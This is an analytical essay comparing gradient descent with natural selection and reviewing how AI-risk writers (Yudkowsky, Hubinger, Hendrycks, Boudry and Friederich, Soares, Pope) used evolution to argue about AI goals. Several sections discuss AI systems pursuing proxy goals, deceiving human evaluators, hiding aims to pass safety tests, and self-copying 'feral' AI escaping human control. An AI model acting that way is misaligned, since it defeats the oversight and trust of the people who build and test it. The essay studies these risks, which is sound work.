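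Whitelam and colleagues point out that their proof does not require a population. A process without reproduction does not meet Lewontin's conditions, so their result links gradient descent to trial and error rather than to natural selection. Grimmer objects that biology has no counterpart to β. Developers usually reduce the learning rate during training. To describe this in Whitelam's terms, a biologist would have to suppose that the environment's "temperature" was falling or that the species' mutation rate was dropping on a schedule.

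### Gradient descent from population genetics

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, start instead from a biological model by John Gillespie and Allen Orr. In this model, a population has adapted to its environment, the environment changes, and the population adapts again. The version that Kucharavy and colleagues use makes three assumptions:

- Each organism has only one copy of its genome.
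- Selection is strong compared with chance.
- Mutations are so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next one matters.

The corresponding algorithm tries several random changes to a network's parameters, scores each one separately, and keeps the best if it reduces the loss. Kucharavy and colleagues prove that this approaches a step of stochastic gradient descent as the number of changes tried goes to infinity and their size goes to zero. Within a small enough region, a smooth loss is close to a tilted plane. The best small step on a tilted plane is straight downhill, and with enough random changes, one will point almost exactly that way.

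The number of random tries needed to find a direction close to the gradient is a serious weakness in large networks. In two dimensions, one random direction in six falls within 30 degrees of the gradient. In three dimensions it is one in fifteen, and in a hundred dimensions about one in 10³¹. Kucharavy and colleagues acknowledge that coming this close is unrealistic above a hundred dimensions, and modern networks can have billions of dimensions.

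They reply that a step need not be close to the gradient to be useful. Even the steps of stochastic gradient descent point in different directions. When they compared the steps that different mini-batches of four images would produce, the most common angle between them was 80 degrees. They then used their algorithm to train a network of 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, with only 20 random tries per step. After 800 steps, the network was right more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

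The experiment shows that the algorithm can learn, but not that it learns by approximating the gradient. The random steps that reduced the loss were about as far apart in direction as any two random steps. If they had all been within 30 degrees of the gradient, they would have been within 60 degrees of one another. The working algorithm is therefore far from the limit that the theorem describes.

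Kucharavy and colleagues also use the comparison to test the common idea that networks at flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely change the loss, cope better with new data. In biology, a flat fitness peak protects organisms against mutations but does not necessarily prepare them for a new environment. They trained networks on eight of the ten digits and then introduced the other two. Networks at flatter minima were better at reading noisy images but no better with the new digits. This is one small experiment on a simple task, but the researchers used the model from biology to decide what to look for.

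### Gradient descent as a line of descent

Grimmer's derivation comes closest to natural selection. It starts with an asexual population. Each genotype is a list of real numbers, like a network's parameters. An organism's fitness depends only on its genotype and the environment, not on the other organisms present. Mutation adds small random numbers that favour no direction.

The derivation follows a small group within this population. If the group's genotypes have variance *V*, selection moves their average by *V* times the slope of log fitness. To match this with training, we can set an organism's fitness to e^(−loss), so that reducing the loss by 0.1 gives about 10.5 per cent more offspring. Selection then moves the group down the slope of the loss, with *V* as the learning rate.

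Mutation keeps adding to the group's variance, and the approximation fails once the group spreads too far. Grimmer therefore narrows the group by following a random part of it. By chance, that part's average will differ somewhat from the whole group's, which has the same effect as adding noise to the training. The variance of this noise has to be

μ² − (*V*′ − *V*),

where μ² is the variance that mutation adds in each generation and *V*′ is the group's variance in the next one.

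Suppose μ² is 0.01. If the learning rate stays at 0.05, the noise has a variance of 0.01. If the learning rate falls to 0.04, the variance rises to 0.02, because the derivation discards more of the group. The learning rate cannot rise by more than 0.01 in a generation, because variance cannot be negative.

Grimmer concludes that stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates evolution once this noise is added and the steps are small enough. But a single run simulates only one line of descent. To reconstruct the population, someone would have to run many lineages and give more weight to those with higher accumulated fitness. Developers don't usually do this, and they don't add Grimmer's noise, so even on his account ordinary training does not simulate evolution.

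Adam needs more changes. Its step sizes depend on the current gradient, whereas a group's variance must exist before selection acts on it. Grimmer solves this by using only earlier gradients. Momentum is a bigger problem, because a population stops moving when selection stops. His altered version, Adam-DLS, uses past gradients to choose a group that varies more in the direction of past movement. Selection then has more variation to act on in that direction, which has a similar effect to momentum.

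He illustrates the benefit with a standard test problem shaped like a narrow, curving ridge. Plain gradient ascent has to take tiny steps to avoid falling off the sides, so noise dominates and it mostly wanders. A long, thin group can take large steps along the ridge and small ones across it.

### Evolution strategies

Developers can also train a network by scoring random changes and using the scores to estimate the gradient. Modern evolution strategies, which descend from the methods Rechenberg used on his hinged plate, work this way. The program makes many copies of the current parameters, adds different random numbers to each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original parameters towards the random changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

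The one-parameter example shows why this estimates the slope. Starting from θ = 1, raising θ to 1.1 gives a loss of 7.22, and lowering it to 0.9 gives 8.82. Dividing the difference in loss, −1.60, by the distance of 0.2 between the two values of θ gives −8, the slope we calculated before. With many parameters, the program changes all of them at once. Over many copies, the effects of the other parameters tend to cancel out, which leaves an estimate of each parameter's own slope.

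The program estimates the slope of the average score across the cloud of copies, not the slope at the cloud's centre. Grimmer notes that Lande's equation averages in the same way over a population. Both the program and natural selection therefore favour settings whose neighbours also do well, which is related to survival of the flattest.

A popular version called CMA-ES also adjusts the shape of the cloud. It spreads the copies widely where the slope changes little and keeps them close together where it changes sharply. Frank contrasts this with natural populations, which tend to lose variation in the directions where selection is strongest, because the best variants take over. Mutation may take a long time to restore that variation, whereas CMA-ES maintains enough to keep moving. Grimmer adds that real mutations are blind, whereas CMA-ES directs its mutations towards what has worked before.

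In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues applied a simple evolution strategy at large scale to reinforcement-learning problems. Reinforcement learning usually explores by varying a model's actions, but their method varied the parameters that determine those actions. Kucharavy and colleagues write that, with enough computing power, evolutionary methods outperformed reinforcement learning on a range of complex tasks. Whitelam and colleagues more cautiously describe the 2017 results as competitive with gradient-based methods.

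In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues extended the approach to large language models. They fine-tuned pretrained models with billions of parameters, using only about 30 random changes per step. With so few changes and so many parameters, the estimated direction is almost at right angles to the true gradient, so the method can work only if most of the random movement does little harm.

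Evolution strategies average random changes. If the changes are small enough for the loss to be approximately linear, any average of two downhill steps also goes downhill. Kucharavy and colleagues doubt that averaging helps. They argue that useful changes point in very different directions, so a mixture of two may not be useful. This could be true of large steps, but it does not apply in the limit of small steps, where their own theorem holds.

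### Where the results stop applying

Fisher's theorem can fail once there is mutation. Suppose every organism in a population initially has a fitness of 3, but one in ten of their offspring is a mutant with a fitness of 1, and mutants always breed true. At first, selection has no variation to act on, so mean fitness falls from 3 to 2.8 in one generation. It eventually settles at 2.7, where selection removes mutants as fast as mutation produces them.

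Mean fitness can also fall when organisms affect one another's fitness, as with the plants that all grow tall and waste resources on trunks. Gradient descent has a comparable limit, because it reliably reduces the loss only if its steps are small. With a learning rate of 0.6 instead of 0.1, the first step in the one-parameter example overshoots to θ = 5.8, and the loss rises from 8 to 15.68.

Harris shows that the outcome of selection depends heavily on where new variants come from. In his model, AI systems design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each successor gets. A successor may have little in common with the system that designed it, so fitness need not rise and can approach zero. However, fitness converges on the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of exact copies. If deceiving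 human evaluators adds to a system's fitness, selection favours deception as well as ability. The model describes selection among many systems, not the training of a single system.

Grimmer's derivation depends on lineages never mixing, but sexual reproduction mixes them. This matters because humans, the usual precedent for AI, reproduce sexually. Lande's equation applies to sexual species, but only to the part of their variation that offspring reliably inherit when genes are shuffled.

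Genomes also consist of discrete letters, so strictly speaking there is no gradient between one letter and another. Grimmer replies that evolution can occur in any material with inheritance, variation and differential reproduction, including one with continuous genotypes. That is true, but it does not show that our own evolution followed a gradient. He also replies, more convincingly, that biologists have long used continuous equations such as Lande's to describe how traits evolve. Leg length, for example, depends on so many genes that it varies almost smoothly across a population.

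All these derivations start from mutation and selection, or at least from trial and error, but adaptation may not require either. *Natural Induction* (Buckley, Lewens and colleagues, 2024) describes a physical network whose parts are joined by connections that stretch like springs and slowly give way under tension. After a disturbance, the network settles into an arrangement that relieves some of the tension. While it stays there, the connections give way a little, which makes similar arrangements easier to reach after the next disturbance. Over many disturbances, the network increasingly settles into arrangements with exceptionally low tension, lower than it reached at first, without reproduction or any reward for the network as a whole.

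Buckley, the computer scientist Richard Watson and their colleagues conclude that adaptation can arise without either a designer or natural selection. This contradicts Dawkins's universal Darwinism if the network really adapts, but they concede that biologists have not agreed on a definition of adaptation. They also say that artificial neural networks learn by gradient methods, without variation and selection at any level. Frank's formula is compatible with this, because two processes can fit the same formula without one being a kind of the other.

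### Why the update rule does not determine the goal

Buckley and colleagues also explain why learners can draw different conclusions from the same examples. Someone who has seen two white swans might conclude that all swans are white, that all animals are white, or that these two are white and every other swan is pink. The conclusion a learning system reaches depends on its internal structure as well as on the examples it has seen.

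The same problem arises in the force-metric-bias law. Suppose a program in the red-door maze has two parameters, *a* for its attraction to doors and *b* for its attraction to red things. Every door in training is red, so only *a* + *b* affects the loss, which is lowest when their sum is 1. Both parameters start at zero and always have the same gradient.

If *a* and *b* have the same step size, training ends with both at 0.5. If the step size for *b* is ten times as large, training ends with *a* at about 0.09 and *b* at about 0.91. The two programs have equally low loss, and both followed the same law, **Mf**. But in a maze with blue doors and red objects, the first program has no preference between them, while the second chooses almost entirely by colour.

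The difference comes from the metric, which the law does not specify. In natural selection the metric depends on the variation in a population, while in gradient descent it depends on the developers' choice of method. The result also depends on what each parameter does, where training starts and which examples it includes. So even if we set aside the dispute over whether training resembles evolution or an animal's learning within its lifetime, we cannot infer from a shared update rule which goal, if any, a system will acquire.

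## The texts: how AI-risk writers used evolution as a precedent

Writers on AI risk have drawn three conclusions from evolution. The most common is that training may produce AI systems with goals other than those their developers trained them for, just as natural selection produced beings that want things other than reproductive success. Carl Shulman, Nick Bostrom and Ajeya Cotra treated evolution as a search that found human-level intelligence, and considered how much computation it would take to repeat the search. Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves, because people copy the successful ones and abandon the rest.

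Each conclusion could be true without the others. Evolution could be a good guide to the goals of trained systems even if those systems never reproduce. The amount of computation it took to evolve humans has no bearing on the goals an AI system would have. AI systems could spread by natural selection even if their training had nothing in common with evolution.

### Yudkowsky's essays

The argument about goals goes back at least to Yudkowsky's essays of 2007 and 2008. *An Alien God* (2007) is about apparent purpose in nature. Foxes look designed to catch rabbits, and rabbits look designed to escape foxes. It would be strange for a single designer to want both. Yudkowsky explains that each breeding population undergoes its own selection. Genes that help foxes catch rabbits spread among foxes, and genes that help rabbits escape spread among rabbits.

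Nothing in either process favours kindness, even when it has no downside. Old elephants, for example, starve when their last set of teeth falls out. A gene that gave them a painless death instead would not spread, because elephants of that age have stopped breeding. The essay does not mention AI, but it argues for premise 1 of the argument from evolution to AI, that natural selection is a mindless optimizer.

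In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky turns to premise 3 and asks why natural selection did not make humans want inclusive fitness itself. A person who wanted only that would not need a separate desire for food. They would eat because they knew that starving people leave no descendants, and they would stop eating sweets once sweets became harmful. Yudkowsky thinks such a being is possible in principle.

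His explanation is that animals learned from rewards long before any of them could plan far ahead, and the rewards had to come soon after the behaviour. An animal cannot work out that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and breed in spring, but its brain can make fat taste good. Selection built up many such rewards, for food, sex, nests, allies and helping siblings. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. This was a much smaller change than replacing all those rewards with a single goal, and nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness until the twentieth century.

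The explanation relies on particular limits of evolution. Evolution could not redesign the whole brain at once, and the first brains were too simple to represent distant goals. Yudkowsky allows that another billion years of natural selection might produce true fitness-maximizers. The essay therefore gives a reason to expect the same result from training only if training has similar limits.

In *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008), Yudkowsky classed both evolution and intelligence as optimization processes, because both can find rare outcomes that rank high by some standard among a vast number of possibilities. He also proposed measuring their power in bits, with each bit halving the remaining possibilities. Finding the best of the 32 fence widths takes five bits, and a knockout tournament among 1,024 players supplies ten.

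We can apply this measure to a breeder, an engineer or a training run, but it only shows how narrow a target the process hit. Two processes that supply the same number of bits may produce very different things, and neither has to produce something with a goal.

### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues drew on the comparison to define terms for machine learning. A base optimizer searches through possible algorithms for one that scores well, as gradient descent does when it adjusts a network. If the algorithm it finds also runs a search, that algorithm is a mesa-optimizer. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because the learned optimizer is one level below the process that produced it.

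| Term | Meaning | Counterpart in human evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | The process that searches for a learned algorithm | Natural selection |
| Base objective | The criterion that process scores by | Inclusive fitness |
| Mesa-optimizer | A learned algorithm that runs its own search | The human brain |
| Mesa-objective | The criterion that the learned algorithm's search scores by | Food, sex, company and so on |

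The base objective is a selection criterion. The mesa-objective is an acquired goal in the strict sense that the system represents it and uses it to guide its search. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in other situations.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also separates two problems that the word "misalignment" can refer to. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want. Karl Sims's creatures, which scored well by falling over, were an outer alignment failure. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. People's use of contraception is an inner alignment failure, as would be a program's search for red things when it was rewarded for reaching doors.

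Hubinger and colleagues first use evolution to illustrate these definitions, and say the analogy would not survive close scrutiny. But later in the paper they use evolution as an example in three arguments about machine learning.

The first of these concerns when a base optimizer will produce a mesa-optimizer. Suppose that a system will face *N* different situations, each of which requires different behaviour. The base optimizer can prepare a response to each one in advance, or it can build a system that works out a response when the time comes. The total optimization applied to each situation is

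(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *P* is the total optimization, in bits, that the base optimizer can supply.
- *x* is the optimization that the learned system does for itself in each situation.
- *f*(*x*) is what the base optimizer must spend to build a system capable of *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits, each bit of the system's own search takes ten bits to build, and that search can supply at most 50 bits. With five situations, preparing every response in advance supplies 200 bits for each, while building the full search supplies 100 + 50 = 150. With 100 situations, preparation supplies only 10 bits for each, while building the full search supplies 5 + 50 = 55. Search does better in the more varied environment because the system can use all 50 bits in every situation.

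Hubinger and colleagues suggest that plants and humans fit this pattern. Plants have simple responses that selection tuned in advance, while humans can find good responses to situations that none of their ancestors met. Hubinger and colleagues call their calculation a toy model, and it makes the strong assumption that every situation requires entirely different behaviour. The calculation gives a reason to expect more search in systems trained on varied tasks, but no estimate of how varied the tasks must be.

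"Risks from Learned Optimization" then explains why a mesa-optimizer might pursue a proxy, a goal that usually goes along with the base objective. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Selection can much more easily make stubbed toes hurt. Similarly, training might produce a cleaning robot that tries to maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It would clean floors well until it discovered that it could get more dust by vacuuming the soil out of a plant pot.

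The remaining argument is about how evolution differs from training. Natural selection acts on DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, so there is pressure to keep the description of the brain short. A general ability to search is one way to do this, because a short description of how to search can replace a long list of responses. Gradient descent sets a network's parameters directly, so it does not create the same pressure. Early humans also could not learn about DNA from what they saw and heard, so selection would have had to build in a model of it to make them care about their genes. An AI system may more easily learn about its base objective, depending on its training data.

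In these arguments, the evolutionary examples of plants, children and DNA make the proposed mechanisms easier to understand, but they don't establish whether the mechanisms operate in neural networks. Hubinger and colleagues describe their work as speculative. In 2019 they thought that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether future systems would.

### The 2025 book

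In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution to support a much stronger conclusion. One of their examples is the artificial sweetener sucralose. It satisfies the taste for sweetness that once led people to scarce calories, but it supplies almost no energy.

Yudkowsky and Soares use ice cream to argue that such results are hard to predict. An observer who knew only that human ancestors needed energy would probably not have guessed that people would love a frozen dessert. They conclude that a mature AI system's preferences would be practically impossible to predict and would almost certainly not match ours, no matter how developers trained it.

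People's liking for sucralose is good evidence that an acquired goal can differ from the selection criterion. The evidence that such goals are unpredictable is weaker, because an observer who studied how human ancestors responded to food could have predicted a liking for sweet and fatty things, though not for ice cream in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares also chose their examples after the fact, and many other human desires, such as the desire to protect one's children, still serve roughly the function for which selection favoured them. We cannot conclude from a single evolutionary history that a match between goal and criterion is almost impossible, because we would need to know how often training produces large differences.

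### The cost of repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) examines an argument made by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. Both reasoned that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers, who can plan, should eventually be able to produce it too. In the simplest version of the argument, engineers could do this by running an evolutionary process on a fast enough computer.

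Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) estimates how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of animal neural activity in one year. It assumes that all animals together had 10²⁵ neurons at any one time. The computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending mainly on how detailed the model of a neuron had to be. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

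Cotra (2020), in a report on forecasting AI from biological comparisons, included a similar estimate that she called the evolution anchor. It takes a tiny worm as the typical ancestor:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra weighted this estimate at 10 per cent in her forecast and gave more weight to estimates that start from the size of the human brain.

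The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Cotra's figure is about 200 trillion times as large.

Such figures make more sense as upper bounds than as predictions. Most of the insects and worms in the count were not human ancestors, and much of the selection acted on traits like immunity and digestion. Natural selection also relied on random mutations, whereas gradient descent calculates how to adjust a model's parameters to reduce its error. Developers can also train a model on text that people have already written, and evolution had no equivalent. Today's models can hold conversations and write software after far less computation than Cotra's figure, so at least those abilities do not require computation on the scale of evolution.

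But the figures may not be upper bounds, because they count only the activity of nervous systems. A computer might also have to simulate some of the rest of the world, such as the weather, food and bodies that determined which animals survived.

Shulman and Bostrom concentrate on another problem, an observation selection effect. Observers will find that intelligent life evolved on their own planet whether it evolves on one suitable planet in ten or only one in 10²⁰, because the other planets have no observers. If the smaller chance were correct, an engineer might have to repeat Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations 10²⁰ times before expecting a success.

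How much we can infer from our existence depends on a disputed question about probability. According to the self-indication assumption, we should favour theories on which more observers exist. That would favour the one-in-ten theory, because it implies far more inhabited planets. Philosophers who reject this assumption need other evidence.

Shulman and Bostrom find evidence in animals such as octopuses and crows, whose ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses, so the selection effect does not explain why octopuses are clever. These animals' abilities suggest that considerable intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve once simple nervous systems existed. We cannot infer from them how hard it was to evolve simple nervous systems, or to get from these animals' level of intelligence to ours.

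This use of evolution is in tension with the argument about goals. Engineers may need less computation than evolution did because they can calculate gradients, choose the data and design the network. Each of these advantages is also a difference between training and evolution, and so a possible reason to doubt that the two will produce similar goals.

### Natural selection among AI systems

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler speculated that machines would one day rule over humans as humans rule over horses and dogs. Hendrycks (2023) develops this idea more carefully in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and because it tends to produce selfish behaviour, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

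Hendrycks uses Lewontin's conditions to support the first premise. AI systems vary because different groups build them for different purposes. New systems resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and designs. Some systems spread more than others because customers prefer them or competitors imitate them. Hendrycks says exact copying is unnecessary. His example is web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

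AI generations could also be very short. Hendrycks thinks that millions or billions of them might pass within a human lifetime, and that selection depends on the number of generations rather than years.

For the second premise, he imagines companies that give their AI agents different rules. One agent must never break the law, while another only has to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. It makes little difference if some developers build well-behaved agents, because other developers' agents will outcompete them.

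This argument does not depend on what happens inside a model during training. Hendrycks criticises earlier accounts of AI risk, including that of Hubinger and colleagues, for relying on flaws in training, which he considers fragile mechanisms. He also defines selfishness by effects rather than motives, so an AI system behaves selfishly if it spreads its own information, often at others' expense, even if it wants nothing. A system that takes over a task and leaves people unemployed can count as selfish even if it has no concept of a person.

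The first premise is easy to accept in a weak form, but that form does not establish much. Hendrycks lists ten kinds of thing that meet the conditions, including languages, musical genres, car designs and legal systems, and writes that fairer and more efficient legal systems tend to survive. So even on his account, selection can favour traits that people want, and the conditions do not specify which traits it will favour.

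Whether the weaker rule spreads depends heavily on the environment. Suppose one agent in a hundred follows it, and such agents leave 5 per cent more copies per generation than the others. After 100 generations they will make up about 57 per cent of the population. If inspections and angry customers cause them to leave 5 per cent fewer copies instead, their share will fall to about 0.006 per cent, even though Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases.

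Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness adds to the difficulty. If any behaviour that spreads a system's information counts as selfish, then selection favours selfishness almost by definition, but a system might spread because it is honest and people trust it. Hendrycks therefore needs the further claim that deception and power-seeking will usually spread better than honesty. He supports this by arguing that companies under competitive pressure will hand over more decisions to AI systems, check them less often, and reward those that only appear useful.

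He anticipates the objection that people choose which AI systems to copy, which would make this artificial selection, like the breeding of dogs. He answers that competition severely limits people's choices. If a company picks the most competitive system because it would otherwise go bankrupt, he sees little point in calling the choice artificial. He concludes that nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection.

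### The reply from domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They rely on Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which populations differ along several dimensions, such as how faithfully traits are inherited and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Typical cases of natural selection lie in one region of this space and marginal cases further away. Computer viruses, for example, spread at different rates, but most do not mutate, and empires grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce.

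AI development differs from typical cases of natural selection. Digital copying is so accurate that new variants may come mainly from designers instead of copying errors. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so a model does not inherit only from its predecessors. Developers can also make large changes at once, which natural selection rarely does.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent people do the selecting. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with animal breeding. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions because dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce unequally. But breeders have favoured gentle and obedient dogs in many breeds, and have killed dogs that attacked people or prevented those dogs from reproducing. Their selection produces the traits they want rather than the selfishness that blind selection tends to produce.

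They therefore accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI, but relies on what happens in the wild to predict that it will produce selfishness.

Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich regard AI systems as domesticated by this standard, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. They point out that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them for lethality, as some people have bred dogs for aggression.

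Competition could still push companies towards dangerous products. In a 2025 essay with the same title, Boudry replies that customers want safe products and that other competitive industries have become safer. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers, and public fear of radiation led to very strict rules for nuclear power. He adds that even hostile governments would not want AI systems that might turn against them.

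These examples only partly support him. A plane crash is highly visible, and people can usually find out which airline was responsible. Hendrycks is most worried about behaviour that nobody detects, and customers cannot punish that. The nuclear example is evidence for regulation at least as much as for competition.

Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems that hide their real aims to survive selection. They object that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They know of no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up gradually over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it.

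Some of Charles Ofria's digital organisms survived his test by not reproducing during it. They suggest how such a build-up could begin, because none of them needed a hidden aim to start with. Something similar could happen if a company tested its AI systems for safety and customers then chose among the systems that passed based on how much money each earned. But Ofria's organisms copied themselves after passing the test, whereas people still decide whether to copy a commercial model.

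For this reason, Boudry and Friederich make an exception for AI systems that "go feral". A domestic animal goes feral when it escapes and breeds without human control. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the result could be very dangerous. Escape alone would not guarantee blind selection, because intelligent systems might plan their own successors. In February 2025 Boudry saw no indication that AI was heading towards such competition.

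The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much control people have and will keep. Hendrycks thinks competition will leave them with little choice, while Boudry and Friederich think human choices still determine which traits spread. Boudry also admits that breeding has limits. Dogs still bite, and thousands of years of domestication have not removed the instinct for self-preservation from cattle and pigs. But farm animals inherited that instinct from wild ancestors, which today's AI systems don't have.

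### Yudkowsky's conditions for evolution

Yudkowsky had set a much stricter standard for literal uses of evolution than Hendrycks did. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, which a later repost dates to 17 November 2007, replies to Perry Metzger's claim that selection pressure exists wherever competitors have limited resources and can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky's objection is that Metzger does not say how much pressure there would be. To build complex adaptations, he argues, evolution needs all of the following:

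- things that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a lasting correlation between the two
- very accurate inheritance over many generations
- frequent births that replace a large part of the population
- many repetitions of the whole process.

Corporations fail several of these conditions. They compete, die and sometimes create new companies, but a new company may have little in common with its parent, partly because the parent's chief executive cannot be copied. If a company no longer resembles its ancestors of four generations ago, the effects of earlier selection are lost. Yudkowsky compares this with DNA, which cells copy with about one error per 100 million letters. That is accurate enough for a gene with a 3 per cent advantage to spread through a population over 768 generations and for another gene that depends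 on it to arise afterwards.

Selection can remove bad companies. If half of all companies failed in each round, survival would supply one bit of selection per round, or ten bits after ten rounds. A complex business plan may take hundreds of bits to specify, and people supply nearly all of them by thinking. Stars that burn out quickly also disappear, but later stars do not inherit the features of those that lasted, so astronomers should not expect stars to contain machinery for prolonging their lives.

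Yudkowsky's other example is tiny machines that copy themselves. Engineers could encrypt the machines' instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble the rest. Almost no working variants would then arise, and with so little variation the selection term of the Price equation would be close to zero. The machines might still consume the Earth, but they would not evolve much.

A reader's comment under the essay points out that a trait does not have to be complex to be dangerous. Suppose that self-copying machines have a circuit that stops them after a while, and one mutant lacks it. The mutant's descendants could take over in a single round of selection. Yudkowsky's conditions are therefore a good test of whether selection could produce an elaborate strategy, but not of whether it could spread a simple, harmful defect. AI systems that copied themselves might be dangerous long before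 they met all seven conditions.

By Yudkowsky's standard, successive commercial models have not gone through much evolution. There have been few generations, and engineers redesign a great deal between them. Market selection may help determine which models people use, but engineering and training account for most of what those models can do.

Training a single model by gradient descent doesn't meet even the first condition for natural selection, because nothing replicates. Yudkowsky's comparison between evolution and AI therefore depends on evolution and training both being optimization processes, a much wider class that also includes human engineering. The objection that neural networks do not breed doesn't defeat this comparison. But knowing that a process optimizes tells us very little about what it will build, so most of the support for the comparison has to come from specific mechanisms,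 such as the advantage of simple proxies.

### What these writers took from Dennett and Holland

Dennett's influence is easiest to document in the debate over literal natural selection. Hendrycks cites *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* when he says that Darwinian ideas apply in many fields outside biology. Boudry and Friederich cite it for the claim that natural selection is a substrate-neutral algorithm. But Hendrycks could have made his argument without Dennett, since he takes his conditions for natural selection from Lewontin and a more precise version of them from Godfrey-Smith. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument in a section that, by its own account, draws heavily on Hendrycks, so Dennett's influence there may be only indirect.

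The link between Dennett and the argument about goals is an inference. *An Alien God* cites Darwin's letters and a 1966 book by the biologist George Williams, and *Thou Art Godshatter* cites neither Dennett nor Holland. Yudkowsky certainly knew some of Dennett's work, because his 2007 essay *Belief in Belief* discusses one of Dennett's ideas about religion. His account of design without a designer also resembles Dennett's, but he could have learned the same things from Williams, or from Tooby and Cosmides, whose phrase about adaptation-executers he borrowed.

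Hubinger and colleagues list 35 references, none of them to Dennett or Holland. They cite Yudkowsky for his measure of optimization power and for the term "optimization daemon", which they trace to discussions of humans and evolution. They introduced "mesa-optimizer" partly to replace that term, because they thought it made learned optimizers sound too much like people.

Holland's work appears even less in these texts. Hendrycks does not cite him, and Hubinger and colleagues mention genetic algorithms only briefly, as an example of local search. Boudry and Friederich cite a 1991 paper on genetic algorithms co-written by David Goldberg, a former student of Holland's. Holland had shown that people could run the steps of selection on a computer. But these writers took their examples mostly from living things, because they needed a case in which selection had produced beings with goals, and genetic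 algorithms had not produced any.

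## Arguments from the differences between evolution and training

The simplest objection to the argument from evolution is that AI systems did not evolve. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI systems have no reason to develop a drive for power, because natural selection gave humans that drive and will not produce AI. Boudry and Friederich report that others call this false reassurance. One reason these critics give is that survival and power would help with almost any goal, so a system could seek them without having inherited a desire for them.

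Other critics point to more specific differences. A difference weakens the argument only if it removes something that made human goals depart from fitness. Doomimir, the pessimist in the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, admits that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but he doesn't think the differences affect the lessons he draws.

### Learners inside a search

In 2022 Nate Soares described a possible event he called the sharp left turn, in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and at the same moment its good behaviour turns out to be shallow and does not extend with them. This claim is stronger than saying that trained systems may acquire other goals, because it adds that the difference will appear abruptly, in a system that is already powerful.

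Human evolution is the main precedent for the claim that abilities should extend further than good behaviour. When our ancestors learned to reason well, their abilities eventually took people to the Moon, but they kept their old desires and did not adopt fitness as a goal. Yudkowsky, quoted in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), explains that experience corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions. He argues that nothing corrects a goal that matches the training criterion only under training conditions, because it causes no errors during training.

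The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputes premise 4 in a 2023 essay that won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He accepts that training optimizes, but denies that it is the kind of optimization that caused the human jump.

Pope describes evolution as a search over learners. Each animal starts afresh, learns for a lifetime and dies, and selection then slightly changes the population's genes. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In most species all that learning is lost at death, but human culture preserves some of it. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 passed to the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

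So human abilities rose sharply because evolution had been wasting nearly everything animals learned. Gradient descent has no comparable waste to recover, since each step changes the working network itself and the next step starts from the result. Pope writes that to repeat the human case, developers would have to build an inner learner whose own criterion ignored human values, give it billions of times as much optimization as the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. He thinks AI progress could still become very fast, for example if AI systems do AI research, but he doesn't think evolution gives us a reason to expect their good behaviour to fail when that happens.

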